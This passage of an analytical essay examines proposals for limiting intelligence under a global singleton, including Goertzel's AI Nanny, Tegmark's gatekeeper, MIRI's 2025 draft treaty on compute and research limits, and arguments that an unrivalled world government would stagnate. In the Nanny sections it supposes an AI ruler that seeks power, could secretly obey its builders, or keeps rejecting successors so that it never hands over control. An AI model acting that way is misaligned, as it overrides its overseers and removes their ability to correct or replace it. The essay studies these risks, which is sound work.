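Proposals for an intelligence limit usually start with AI systems, the least disputed target. Most allow narrow systems that do one job, such as diagnosing disease.

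Enhanced humans are a harder case. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the "gatekeeper" future, a superintelligence prevents the creation of any other superintelligence but tolerates cyborgs, people who have merged with machines. In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together peacefully because they respect property rights, and nobody limits anyone's intelligence. So it is disputed whether the world needs a limit at all. But a singleton that imposed one could hardly exempt people altogether, because enough enhancement would turn a person into the kind of mind it was trying to prevent.

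Uploads would be even harder to exempt, because they could multiply so quickly. But an upload may be the continued life of someone who used to have a body, and a rule that seems reasonable for software would then restrict a person.

States would lose their independence at the highest level, though how much else they would lose is debatable. A superintelligence might face little threat from a country with an ordinary army but a serious one from a country with its own advanced AI project.

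Distance would make colonies around other stars hard for the singleton to control. If a colony is ten light years away, news of a forbidden experiment takes ten years to reach Earth, and the order to stop it takes another ten to arrive. The singleton would need an overseer at the colony, and an overseer powerful enough to control the colony might also be powerful enough to become a rival.

The case for restricting strong encryption is also disputed. Bostrom's neck cameras would get around encryption by recording people's screens, but machines can exchange encrypted messages without a screen. The singleton would need their keys, access to their inner workings, or a ban on codes it could not break. American arms regulations set a partial precedent by classing cryptographic techniques as a "defense article" and holding back their private use until 1996. *An International Agreement to Prevent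 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites those controls as a precedent for restricting AI research. But far more people rely on encryption now, and weakening it for machines would probably expose the machines' owners as well.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel sketched the main worked-out design for a ruler of this kind. The ruler is meant to delay the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human understanding, until people know how to make it go well.

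Goertzel's case has five premises: nobody can halt technological progress; individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with fewer resources; humans are less and less able to monitor what is going on; a nanny is much easier to build than a machine that would reliably bring about a good Singularity; and a permanent or very long block on new technology is undesirable. Hanson's complaint that nobody has shown data for the growing power of small groups also applies to the second premise.

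The nanny would be a general intelligence "somewhat above the human level". Goertzel explains this as roughly the distance between humans and apes, which most people would not call "somewhat". It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. It would choose its actions by calculating which of them best served a fixed list of goals:

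- It is strongly inhibited from changing these goals.
- It is strongly inhibited from changing its own general intelligence quickly.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It must help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing.
- It must prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
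- It is strongly inhibited from doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- It must keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

The list's ban on threatening technologies implicitly limits everyone else's intelligence, because a machine cleverer than the nanny could presumably interfere with all the nanny's other work. The ban would also cover sufficiently radical human enhancement.

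Goertzel accepts that the nanny, too, will be unable to make itself dramatically more intelligent, and regards this as a temporary drawback. But this limit affects everyone, because a nanny that can't become more intelligent has to stop others from doing so. If it could, it could let others develop as long as it stayed ahead of them.

### Goertzel's answers to objections

One critic asked Goertzel how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. Goertzel compares the nanny to a friendly, intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. That seems a fair answer as long as the nanny's limit on intelligence keeps everyone that far below it. If the nanny ever let people come close to its own intelligence, it might be unable to hold them back.

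A more common worry is that absolute power would corrupt the machine. Goertzel says the proverb describes human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to swap them for selfish ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thinks this applies mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such competitors. But even without them, the nanny would need a great deal of power to fulfil its goals. Goertzel gives it that power at the start, so perhaps the more relevant question is whether it would ever give it up.

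Goertzel concedes that nobody can specify the AI nanny's goals precisely, and that it might misread even the instruction to consider that it had misread something. He calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution, and advises people to gain some experience with the nanny before giving it much power. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

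He agrees that installing a nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would impose it on everybody, or the most powerful states would have to cooperate far more than they do today. He also admits that the builders might secretly program the nanny to obey them. He thinks that an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely, and that the builders would also have to fear that suspicious outsiders might torture them for the password.

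Goertzel finds the idea odious, as he does government, and challenges readers to name a realistic alternative that is less so. The challenge is reasonable if his premises are true, but if they are not, leaving things as they are might be less odious.

### Is a nanny easier to build safely?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in 2012 that building an AI nanny safely would require solving most of the problems of building a fully safe superintelligence. If they are right, Goertzel's fourth premise is false, and the reason for building a nanny first no longer holds.

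The list of goals partly supports their objection. To avoid doing what a large majority would oppose, the nanny has to predict what billions of people would think about plans they have never heard of, some of which they might not understand. To end involuntary death, it needs a definition of "voluntary". Because the nanny controls the world's robots, a slightly wrong definition could be disastrous even if its intelligence is modest.

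Goertzel had already rejected a stronger version of the objection, that a nanny would be harder to build than a safe self-improving AI. He found this wholly implausible because keeping goals fixed while a mind repeatedly rewrites itself raises deep problems that a nearly static machine avoids. He is probably right, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection requires only that *most* of the work be the same. Freezing the machine's intelligence makes its goals easier to preserve, but no easier to state correctly.

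### Gatekeepers, "1984" and narrow AI

One response is to give the ruler less to do. Tegmark's gatekeeper has a single goal, to interfere as little as necessary to prevent another superintelligence, so it does not have to cure disease or work out what majorities want. In Conn's summary, helper robots with slightly subhuman intelligence are everywhere, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

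It is unclear why the gatekeeper's robots have to be subhuman. A superintelligence should be able to supervise minds well above the human level, just as a person can supervise animals much cleverer than mice. Perhaps the gatekeeper sets the limit there because a human-level machine might quickly improve itself. Its goal may also place no value on the development of other minds, so it takes the largest safety margin available. A singleton that valued development for its own sake might set the limit much higher.

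In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently blocks progress towards superintelligence. Nobody has to trust a superhuman ruler, but human overseers can only check what humans can understand, so they probably have to set a lower limit on AI than a superintelligent gatekeeper could.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) lists a version of such a power that uses narrow AI, systems that are very good at particular tasks but have no general intelligence. A nuclear power might use these systems to strengthen its ability to strike first, and unify the world before anyone built a superintelligence. An "AI police", a global surveillance system, could then look for dangerous AI projects. This approach avoids much of the difficulty of giving a general mind the right goals.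 But narrow software could hardly judge the intentions of a general mind, so the AI police would probably have to forbid general AI altogether. Turchin and colleagues also warn that using the first AI to take over the world gives people a motive to militarise AI.

| Design | Who oversees | Limit on other minds | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | A general AI well above humans | Nothing that could threaten the nanny | Within 200 years |
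| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence | No other superintelligence; robots slightly below humans | None |
| "1984" | A human-led state | No superintelligence; some AI research banned | None |
| AI police | Officials using narrow AI | Probably no general AI at all | Depends on the officials |

In all four designs, the overseer's capability partly determines what other minds are allowed to become. A weak overseer is less frightening as a ruler, but it has to limit other minds more strictly.

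### How the overseer's growth sets the limit

Suppose one number could measure capability, and an overseer with capability A could reliably check minds up to a fraction c of its own level. The limit on everyone else would then be L = cA.

If c is one half and the overseer stays at 100, nobody else may ever exceed 50. If the overseer grows by 2 per cent a year, so does the limit, which reaches 100 after 35 years and about 2,600 after 200. Without the limit, minds growing by 5 per cent a year from 50 would reach about 276 after 35 years, so the limit slows their growth considerably but does not stop it.

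No single number really measures capability, and nobody knows the value of c or whether it stays constant as minds become more capable. Still, the example suggests that Goertzel's inhibition against rapid self-improvement, which he includes as a safety measure, could have some of the largest drawbacks of anything on his list. The obvious alternative is a ruler that keeps growing, which brings back the problem of preserving its goals while it changes.

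Better checking would raise the limit without making the ruler more powerful. If c rose from 0.5 to 0.75, an overseer frozen at 100 could let others grow to 75 instead of 50. A singleton that wanted other minds to flourish would therefore have a strong reason to fund research into reading their aims.

That research has a long way to go. Scher and colleagues describe the inner workings of current AI systems as effectively opaque. Researchers can sometimes find internal features that go with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a system made a given choice or how it would act in unfamiliar circumstances. A singleton with total monitoring would have an advantage over today's researchers, because it could inspect every copy of every machine and test them for as long as it liked. It could not inspect human brains in the same way unless it also developed a way to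 read minds. So it might eventually be able to verify machines well enough to free them before it could do the same for enhanced humans.

### Would the nanny hand over power?

The nanny must give up control to an AI more intelligent than itself. With the numbers above, the successor has to be above 100, but the nanny can check minds only up to 50, so it could not verify the successor's aims before handing over control.

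If checking improved until c was greater than 1, the nanny could judge a mind cleverer than itself and would no longer need to keep everyone else below its own level. The 200 years make sense mainly as time for people to make that improvement. If they never do, the nanny has to choose between an unsafe handover and no handover.

Several small steps might be safer than one large one. If c were 1.1, the nanny could approve a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, which could then approve another, and so on. A chain starting at a capability of 100 would need 73 approvals to exceed 100,000. Even if each approval had a 1 per cent chance of letting through a mind with bad aims, the chance of making all 73 without a mistake would be about 48 per cent. If c were even slightly below 1, the chain could not begin.

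Goertzel calls the 200 years "somewhat arbitrary", a number he chose for convenience, and it is unclear whether this is a deadline or a fixed term. The nanny must hand over *within* 200 years, which seems to allow an earlier handover. But when somebody objects that people might learn to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, Goertzel accepts that they would have to wait another 180 and recommends patience. He assumes that life under the nanny would be pleasant and that nobody would die in the meantime. For people who want the Singularity, as Goertzel says he does, this would still be a long delay for no good reason.

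His stated goal also requires only that the successor be more intelligent, not that it be benevolent, though presumably he means a safe successor. If so, the nanny has to decide which candidates are safe, and it can keep rejecting them. Even a nanny that isn't greedy might do this, if it sincerely concluded that it would prevent disease and death better than any machine it could not fully understand.

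A strict date would leave less room for such judgements, but it might force the nanny to hand over power to a dangerous machine if nothing better was available. Goertzel suggests that if the hard problems are unsolved after 200 years, people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, possibly with a more sophisticated condition for ending its rule. This is sensible if the problems really are unsolved, but it shows how a temporary ruler could become permanent. His 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, includes the option of a nanny that prevents the Singularity "eternally".

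A president who refuses to leave office at the end of a term may have to face courts, soldiers and voters, but nobody could force the nanny to leave. Its promise to hand over power is credible only if its builders specified its goal correctly and it never changes that goal, so the handover is not a separate safeguard against a mistake in the goal.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

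Countries could deliberately limit machine intelligence before a singleton exists. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They believe a superintelligence built with current methods would probably not share human aims and could cause human extinction.

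The draft limits the computation that developers may use to train a new AI system. Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a limit of 10²³ for post-training, the further training of an existing model. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10²⁵. People could keep using existing models.

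To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs half the time, they would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small unmonitored set of chips could not break the limit quickly. Larger facilities might have inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, power meters and a way for the coalition to switch off chips remotely.

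Controlling chips would not be enough, because better methods need fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years, and many home computers could do that work within five. The coalition would then have to monitor homes, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and possibly unworkable. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

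The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to spread training over many places, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish this research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general intelligence.

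Checking that people obey the research ban means watching the researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview them, governments could track where they work, and auditors could sit inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and offers of asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The ban looks practical if it only requires watching the smaller groups, but that would be less reassuring if an unknown researcher found a cheap new method.

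This is much less than total monitoring. It is also a useful test of how far monitoring has to spread, because the research ban is meant largely to keep monitoring from reaching everybody's computer. Most people would hardly notice the inspectors if the ban worked, but if it failed, the coalition would have to extend its surveillance or accept that the limit was collapsing.

### How the draft differs from a singleton

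The coalition would have no single ruler. An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would decide unanimously, so either could block the other. Both would keep their own armies and intelligence services and check on each other independently. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but during that year the others could act to ensure it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence. Abecassis, a co-author of the draft, compares the arrangement to former enemies forming a defensive military coalition against an urgent common threat.

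The draft also gives no mind a privileged position. The United States and China would have to obey the same limits as everyone else, whereas Goertzel's nanny stands above the people it restrains. The halt has no fixed end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a research field with a record of several years of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project. Members could dispute whether the conditions had been met, and a dissatisfied power could leave, which nobody could do under the nanny.

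Countries outside the coalition could not buy AI chips without special permission. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. Turchin and colleagues argued in 2019 that a UN agency able to enforce a worldwide AI ban would be functionally equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI. The draft leaves most enforcement to states, but that difference might matter little to a small country facing the United States and China together.

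### Objections and political prospects

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of AI chips and records of researchers' jobs. They answer that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a private company with little public oversight might build an obedient superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is far off or impossible would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

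Other critics think a pause could be short because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problems quickly, and that systems capable enough to do so may already be too dangerous to trust. But a ban on more capable systems prevents researchers from finding out which ones would have been useful. A singleton would face the same difficulty, because it could never observe what the minds it had forbidden would have discovered.

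Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls a ban on superintelligence research misguided, potentially dangerous and ultimately futile. The article criticises a public statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, rather than MIRI's draft, but the charge of futility would apply to both.

Inspectors would also struggle to tell benign AI work from dangerous work, as Scher and colleagues acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). The draft agreement relies mostly on checking that nobody is training large new models, which is easier than checking what existing models are doing. The reasoning was that in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to do much by themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then. Scher and colleagues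 warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would be more invasive. An agreement signed now would probably need those extra controls.

Some lawmakers want to ban superintelligence anyway. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills to do so in the United States and Britain. The American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. That sets the limit at about the human level, well below what most writers mean by the word. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of forbidden systems, and people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also commit the United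 States to seeking international agreements.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, prefers to delay superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent it but could slow research enough to postpone it until 2040. Their plan sets an end date for the delay, and no single ruler could extend it for ever because many governments and companies would have a say in whether to keep to that date.

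A binding agreement still looks unlikely soon. In November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that people had to watch it carefully, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to set up an international framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In December, Trager saw little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development, and proposed an international body to set standards instead.

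## Arguments that a world without rivals would stagnate

An intelligence limit would slow development deliberately. Several writers argue that a singleton would also slow it unintentionally, because a power without rivals loses much of what helps governments notice their mistakes.

### Correction from outside

Bostrom lists several ways the rest of the world can limit the damage when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene more mildly. Some of its people may emigrate. Foreign science and technology may gradually reach it, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would help against a bad singleton, because there would be nobody outside it.

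Suppose a government wrongly believes that a certain crop is poisonous and bans it. If other countries allow the crop, their farmers grow it, nobody there falls ill, and food costs less. Travellers notice, smugglers make money, and eventually the government has to explain why its bread is so expensive. If the ban covers the whole world, nobody eats the crop, so nobody finds out that it is safe or that bread could be cheaper.

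The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes world government partly because people who suffered under its policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. The government would also lose a warning sign. If a country's doctors keep leaving, its officials have good reason to think something is wrong, even when nobody dares to complain.

But the outside correction that a singleton would give up often fails and sometimes kills many people. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's (Assadi 2025, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*), yet nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more influence than its wealth would. It has had a better example next door for decades and has not followed it. When correction does come, it may come as a war or an economic collapse.

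Separate states may still all try similar things. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson observes that policies on pandemics, medicine, finance, schools, nuclear power and aviation have converged around the world. He thinks this is plausibly because officials and experts in different countries now form one community, whose members are reluctant to stray far from its consensus. To that extent, the world may already be losing the correction that rivals provide, even without a single world power.

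### No penalty for standing still

Rivals also punish governments that refuse to change. The economist Bryan Caplan made this argument about totalitarian states in a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib. Such a state lasts only if it can manage the succession of its leaders. While it has freer rivals, it must expose possible successors to foreign influences that may weaken their faith in the system, or it would fall dangerously behind. Without rivals, it could shut those influences out. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government.

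In a later essay, which Assadi quotes, Caplan added that a global totalitarian state could stagnate economically and scientifically without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, because officials can apply the rule "avoid all change" more easily than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

A benevolent singleton would face a milder version of this temptation. It would want to stop only dangerous inventions, but it could not always tell which ones were dangerous. Everyone might see the disaster if it wrongly allowed an invention, while the people who would have benefited from one it wrongly refused would never know. Drug regulators have the same problem, since the public blames them much more readily for a harmful drug than for a useful one that arrives ten years late. At present, patients can at least point to a foreign regulator that has already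 approved the drug.

The loss could be large without anybody noticing. An economy that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 3 per cent a year is 19 times as large. If a singleton grew at the slower rate, its economy would end up about one-seventh the size it could have been at the faster rate. People might still regard that growth as a great success, because they would have no faster economy to compare it with.

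One reply is that people develop things for reasons other than fear of falling behind. They want to cure diseases and understand the universe, and a world at peace could spend its military budget on both. The designers of a singleton could also make development one of its goals. This would probably help a good deal, though the singleton would still have trouble knowing how much faster development could have gone. Bostrom would presumably want them to include this goal, since he regards a general halt to technological development as an existential catastrophe. So he and the critics agree that stagnation would be terrible, and disagree mostly about how likely a singleton is to cause it.

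### Would a world government rot?

A singleton might also get worse at governing as it aged. Hanson's 2021 essay distinguishes systems that tend to innovate and grow from systems that tend to decay. Biospheres slowly accumulate innovations and spread into new environments, and industries with many diverse firms keep improving. But individual organisms decline after an early period of growth, and Hanson thinks individual firms, large computer programs, legal codes and empires do too.

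Hanson explains the process most fully for software. Programmers keep changing a program to add features or to suit new hardware and new customers. The changes are haphazard, so parts of the program that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each further change then affects more parts and is harder to make, until programmers hardly change the program at all. They can tidy its overall structure, or "refactor" it, but this helps only for a while. In the end they nearly always throw the program away and write a new one.

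Laws, too, seem to grow more complex and harder to change. The emperor Justinian had the Roman legal code simplified, which shows that a central ruler can sometimes renew a system from within. But much of Europe benefited only centuries later, when Napoleon, a foreign conqueror, adapted Justinian's version and spread it across the continent.

Some of Hanson's evidence is less gloomy than the word "rot" suggests. He cites research by Daepp and colleagues (2015) that finds no relation between a firm's age and its chance of dying, whereas an ageing animal becomes more likely to die each year. Hanson relies instead on a finding that older firms grow more slowly, but a firm might slow down because it has already won most of its possible customers. He also cites work on how innovation falls when very few firms dominate an industry. Some of that work tests an "inverted U", in which innovation is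 highest at a middling level of competition, so more rivals are not always better. A singleton would still be at the extreme end of the curve, with no rivals.

Hanson's example of nuclear power is closer to a singleton. He blames strict, globally coordinated regulation for making nuclear plants more expensive and greatly limiting what they could achieve. If every country adopts much the same rules, none can show that different rules would have been cheaper and just as safe.

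Hanson does not say firmly which class global governance belongs to, but a difference between his examples seems to largely settle the question. The systems that renew themselves are populations. A biosphere improves because some species die out and others replace them, and an industry improves because bad firms go bankrupt. A singleton's ruling agency is a single unit that by definition prevents anyone from replacing it, so it belongs with individual organisms and firms. The society it governs could still work like an industry.

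Life on Earth also counts against a simple version of the argument, since it has had no rival for billions of years and has not decayed. A system can evidently renew itself without outside rivals, as long as every part of it can be replaced. One of Hanson's readers replied similarly that centralised systems succeed when their parts can fail separately. This reader would have a world government respond to planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else to others.

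No general law makes all complex things age as organisms do, and a digital ruler could keep restoring itself from a perfect copy. But software decays even when its bits are intact, because people's needs and the other machines around it change, and a restored copy is just as out of date as the original. A singleton, unlike a software company, would have the power to stop the world around it from changing, but it would then avoid decay by causing stagnation.

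Hanson also suspects that most species in stable environments slowly decay, and that the few that last are those forced by varied conditions to remain flexible. If so, a singleton would be especially prone to decay, because it would have made its own political environment about as stable as possible.

Bostrom partly answers this argument by warning against picturing every singleton as a huge human bureaucracy. He grants that some singletons would waste a lot on extra layers of administration, but says that whether the waste would exceed the gains from coordination depends on the singleton's structure and technology and on how serious the coordination problems are. A machine might have no ministries and no officials protecting their careers, but it would still have rules. Hanson's examples of software and law suggest that complicated rules become harder to change whether or not people administer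 them. The best protection is probably to have few rules and keep them separate from one another, which Hanson raises as a possibility.

### A world government that works too well

A decaying world government might collapse and make room for something better, although the collapse could be terrible. Hanson thinks a world government based on any existing kind of government would probably not last long, because such governments become less competent at larger scales and many people would regard them as illegitimate. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about one that does last.

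Hanson's worry comes from "futarchy", a form of government he invented in which people vote on what they want and betting markets predict which policies would achieve it. He hopes it would be far more competent than present governments, perhaps competent enough to run the world. But the markets would only predict how to reach a goal, so the outcome would depend on which goal people had chosen.

Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. But its culture could drift, with habits and values changing and nothing to weed out the harmful changes, and its population could shrink comfortably towards extinction. This example is more relevant here than stories about dictators, because a government that keeps people happy and prevents war could easily pass for benevolent.

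The same kind of government could do a lot of good with a different goal. Hanson thinks that a large futarchy committed to a long-term goal that a collapse of civilisation would make impossible might be "just what we need to get us to the stars". In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he expects competent government to increase the differences between places. Places with harmful goals would decline faster, while those with good goals would do much better than before. He thinks this would be good in the long run, though the transition might be painful.

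That optimism depends on having many places. Suppose each government has a 30 per cent chance of choosing a goal under which its society flourishes. With 20 governments choosing independently, the chance that at least one chooses well is 99.9 per cent, and the others could copy it or lose ground to it. With a singleton, the chance is 30 per cent. Real governments copy each other's mistakes, so 99.9 per cent is too high. The example also leaves out the danger that one badly run government destroys the others, but it shows why competence is more worrying in a singleton than in one country among many.

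One could also question Hanson's standard. He uses "adaptive" roughly as a biologist would, to describe a society that is good at surviving and spreading. A contented population that slowly dwindles fails this test, though its members may have done nothing wrong. Whether their decline is a catastrophe depends largely on how much one values the people who would otherwise have lived.

### Knowledge that the centre lacks

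The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a ship is sailing half empty, and another knows that a machine is idle. Prices let them cooperate without sharing everything they know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why it is scarce.

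Total monitoring seems to weaken this argument a lot. Cameras would record the half-empty ship and the idle machine, and a sufficiently capable AI could perhaps combine billions of such facts faster than a market does. But Hayek's later lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (1968), stressed knowledge that nobody has until people compete. No camera can record whether customers would have liked a product that nobody has made. Finding out requires that people be free to try making it, including people the planner considers foolish.

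However, a singleton could leave prices and businesses alone, as liberal states mostly do, and intervene only to prevent catastrophes. Hayek's argument is strong against a singleton that decides what everyone should produce, but fairly weak against one that only looks for weapons.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper recommended "piecemeal" reforms, small enough that reformers can compare what happened with what they expected. If a government remakes a whole society at once, so many things change that nobody can tell which measure caused which result. A worldwide policy also leaves nobody living under the old one to serve as a comparison.

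A singleton could take Popper's advice, and might follow it better than anyone does now. It could choose a hundred districts at random, try a new kind of school in half of them and measure the results for decades. Independent states rarely cooperate on such trials, and when one adopts a policy and prospers, people argue for years about why. Popper's argument is therefore mainly about how a singleton should govern. But he also thought that rulers with great power tend not to hear complaints about their plans, and random trials don't help if people are too afraid to report that the new schools are miserable.

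Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a government that employs nearly all the ablest people sinks into routine or rushes into half-examined schemes, and that only criticism from equally able people outside it can keep its standards high. A superintelligent singleton that limited the intelligence of everyone else would have no such critics. It might still hear complaints from everybody, but nobody could follow its reasoning well enough to find a subtle mistake.

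Would so capable a ruler need critics? Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that even an extremely capable mind would have trouble predicting a society that responds to it. They give the following reasons:

- **Novelty.** When a powerful system starts acting on a society, it creates situations that have never existed before, so past data cannot show how people will respond.
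- **Reflexivity.** People who know that the system is predicting them may change their behaviour because of the prediction.
- **Combinatorial explosion.** The number of possible combinations of everyone's actions is far too large to work through. Twenty people with ten options each already have 10²⁰ combinations.

They also show how a system can do worse by getting better at exploiting patterns in past behaviour. Let J be how well it performs in the real world, θ how hard it exploits the pattern, and πⱼ the behaviour of person j. Then

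dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + Σⱼ (∂J/∂πⱼ)(dπⱼ/dθ)

The first term is the gain if nobody else changes their behavior. The sum is the effect of their responses, which is negative if the responses hurt the system. If these harmful responses are strong enough, the total is negative.

For example, suppose the police notice that people who plan attacks buy a certain chemical, and start watching everyone who buys it. If the plotters didn't react, the police would catch three more of them each year. But the plotters switch to another chemical, and the police lose track of five whom they would otherwise have caught. The police end up catching two fewer a year than before, even though they were right about the pattern.

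Trivedi and colleagues write about how to design AI systems, not about singletons, and their result assumes that other people are free to adapt. A singleton with total monitoring could watch the plotters switch chemicals and then forbid the second one. It could make everybody more predictable by forbidding new behaviour in general, but this would stop inventors and reformers from adapting too. The argument therefore suggests that a singleton that wants to predict society accurately has a motive to prevent new behaviour, not that it would lose control. A singleton that wants only to recognise a few dangerous acts needs much less prediction and has much less of this motive.

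Another of their examples bears on Mill's worry about critics. Young radiologists who train with an AI's annotations learn to spot what it detects. Senior radiologists get out of practice and catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. Doctors then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI is trained further on those confirmations. A competent singleton could similarly make people worse at judging it by being right most of the time.

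### Moral mistakes

Even a ruler with no rivals will notice when a badly designed bridge falls down, but a mistake about values need not produce any failure that the ruler recognises. For example, a singleton that gave no weight to animal suffering could meet every target it had set itself while treating billions of animals horribly.

Mill thought that because people are imperfect, they should try different "experiments of living" and let experience show what each is worth. New Zealand tried one in 1893, when it gave women the vote in national elections. Many people elsewhere said that women's suffrage would ruin families or governments, and for the next few decades they had to explain why it had not ruined New Zealand. The country's experience could not prove that women had a right to vote, but it removed one of the main excuses for denying it. If a singleton had sincerely believed that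 women's suffrage would be ruinous, no country could have tested that belief.

This argument is easy to exaggerate. The world had many independent powers for thousands of years, and most of them allowed slavery for nearly all of that time. Diversity doesn't help much when everyone makes the same mistake. Reformers have also changed societies from within, often when neighbouring societies were no better. They needed the freedom to argue and some chance of winning, and a singleton could in principle allow both.

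Perhaps a singleton could also correct its values by thinking about them. Assadi considers several reasons why people's moral views might converge over time. Many disagreements that look moral may be about facts, such as which policies reduce poverty, and better research could settle them. If there are objective moral truths, careful inquirers might discover them, as physicists discover the laws of nature. Even if there are none, people might come to agree by reflecting on their own values in a suitable way. Assadi raises these possibilities to ask whether rivals could learn to cooperate, and does not claim that any of them is true. If one is, a wise ruler might not need rivals to correct its values.

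A ruler with fixed goals would have no reason to act on what it learned, and one that could revise its goals might make them worse. In a world with several powers, one can take a moral risk while the others wait to see what happens. This seems to be a real advantage, though the record on slavery suggests that the process is very slow.

### Competition can choose badly too

All these arguments rest on the idea that rivalry improves things, but what helps a society beat its rivals may be bad for its people. Assadi calls the result of unrestrained rivalry an "evolutionary future", in which competition produces a world that almost nobody would have chosen.

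Assadi's main example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to flee, die or take up farming themselves. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this if they had had the choice.

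Both sides can use the example of farming. A benevolent singleton in the Stone Age might well have banned it, and for several thousand years that decision would have looked wise. But farming also led to cities, writing and eventually modern medicine. Assadi notes that most people alive today are wealthy, healthy and literate compared with nearly everyone who has ever lived. A ruler that banned farming to protect people from its harms might have prevented all of this without ever knowing.

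Modern conditions may make competition look less severe than it is. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels and still survive, although this probably makes them less competitive. Assadi suggests that people can make such choices because income is far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate less efficient practices. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection may have time to eliminate them.

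Assadi thinks that a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a strong advantage of defence over attack could each prevent an evolutionary future. If it is inevitable without at least one of them, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

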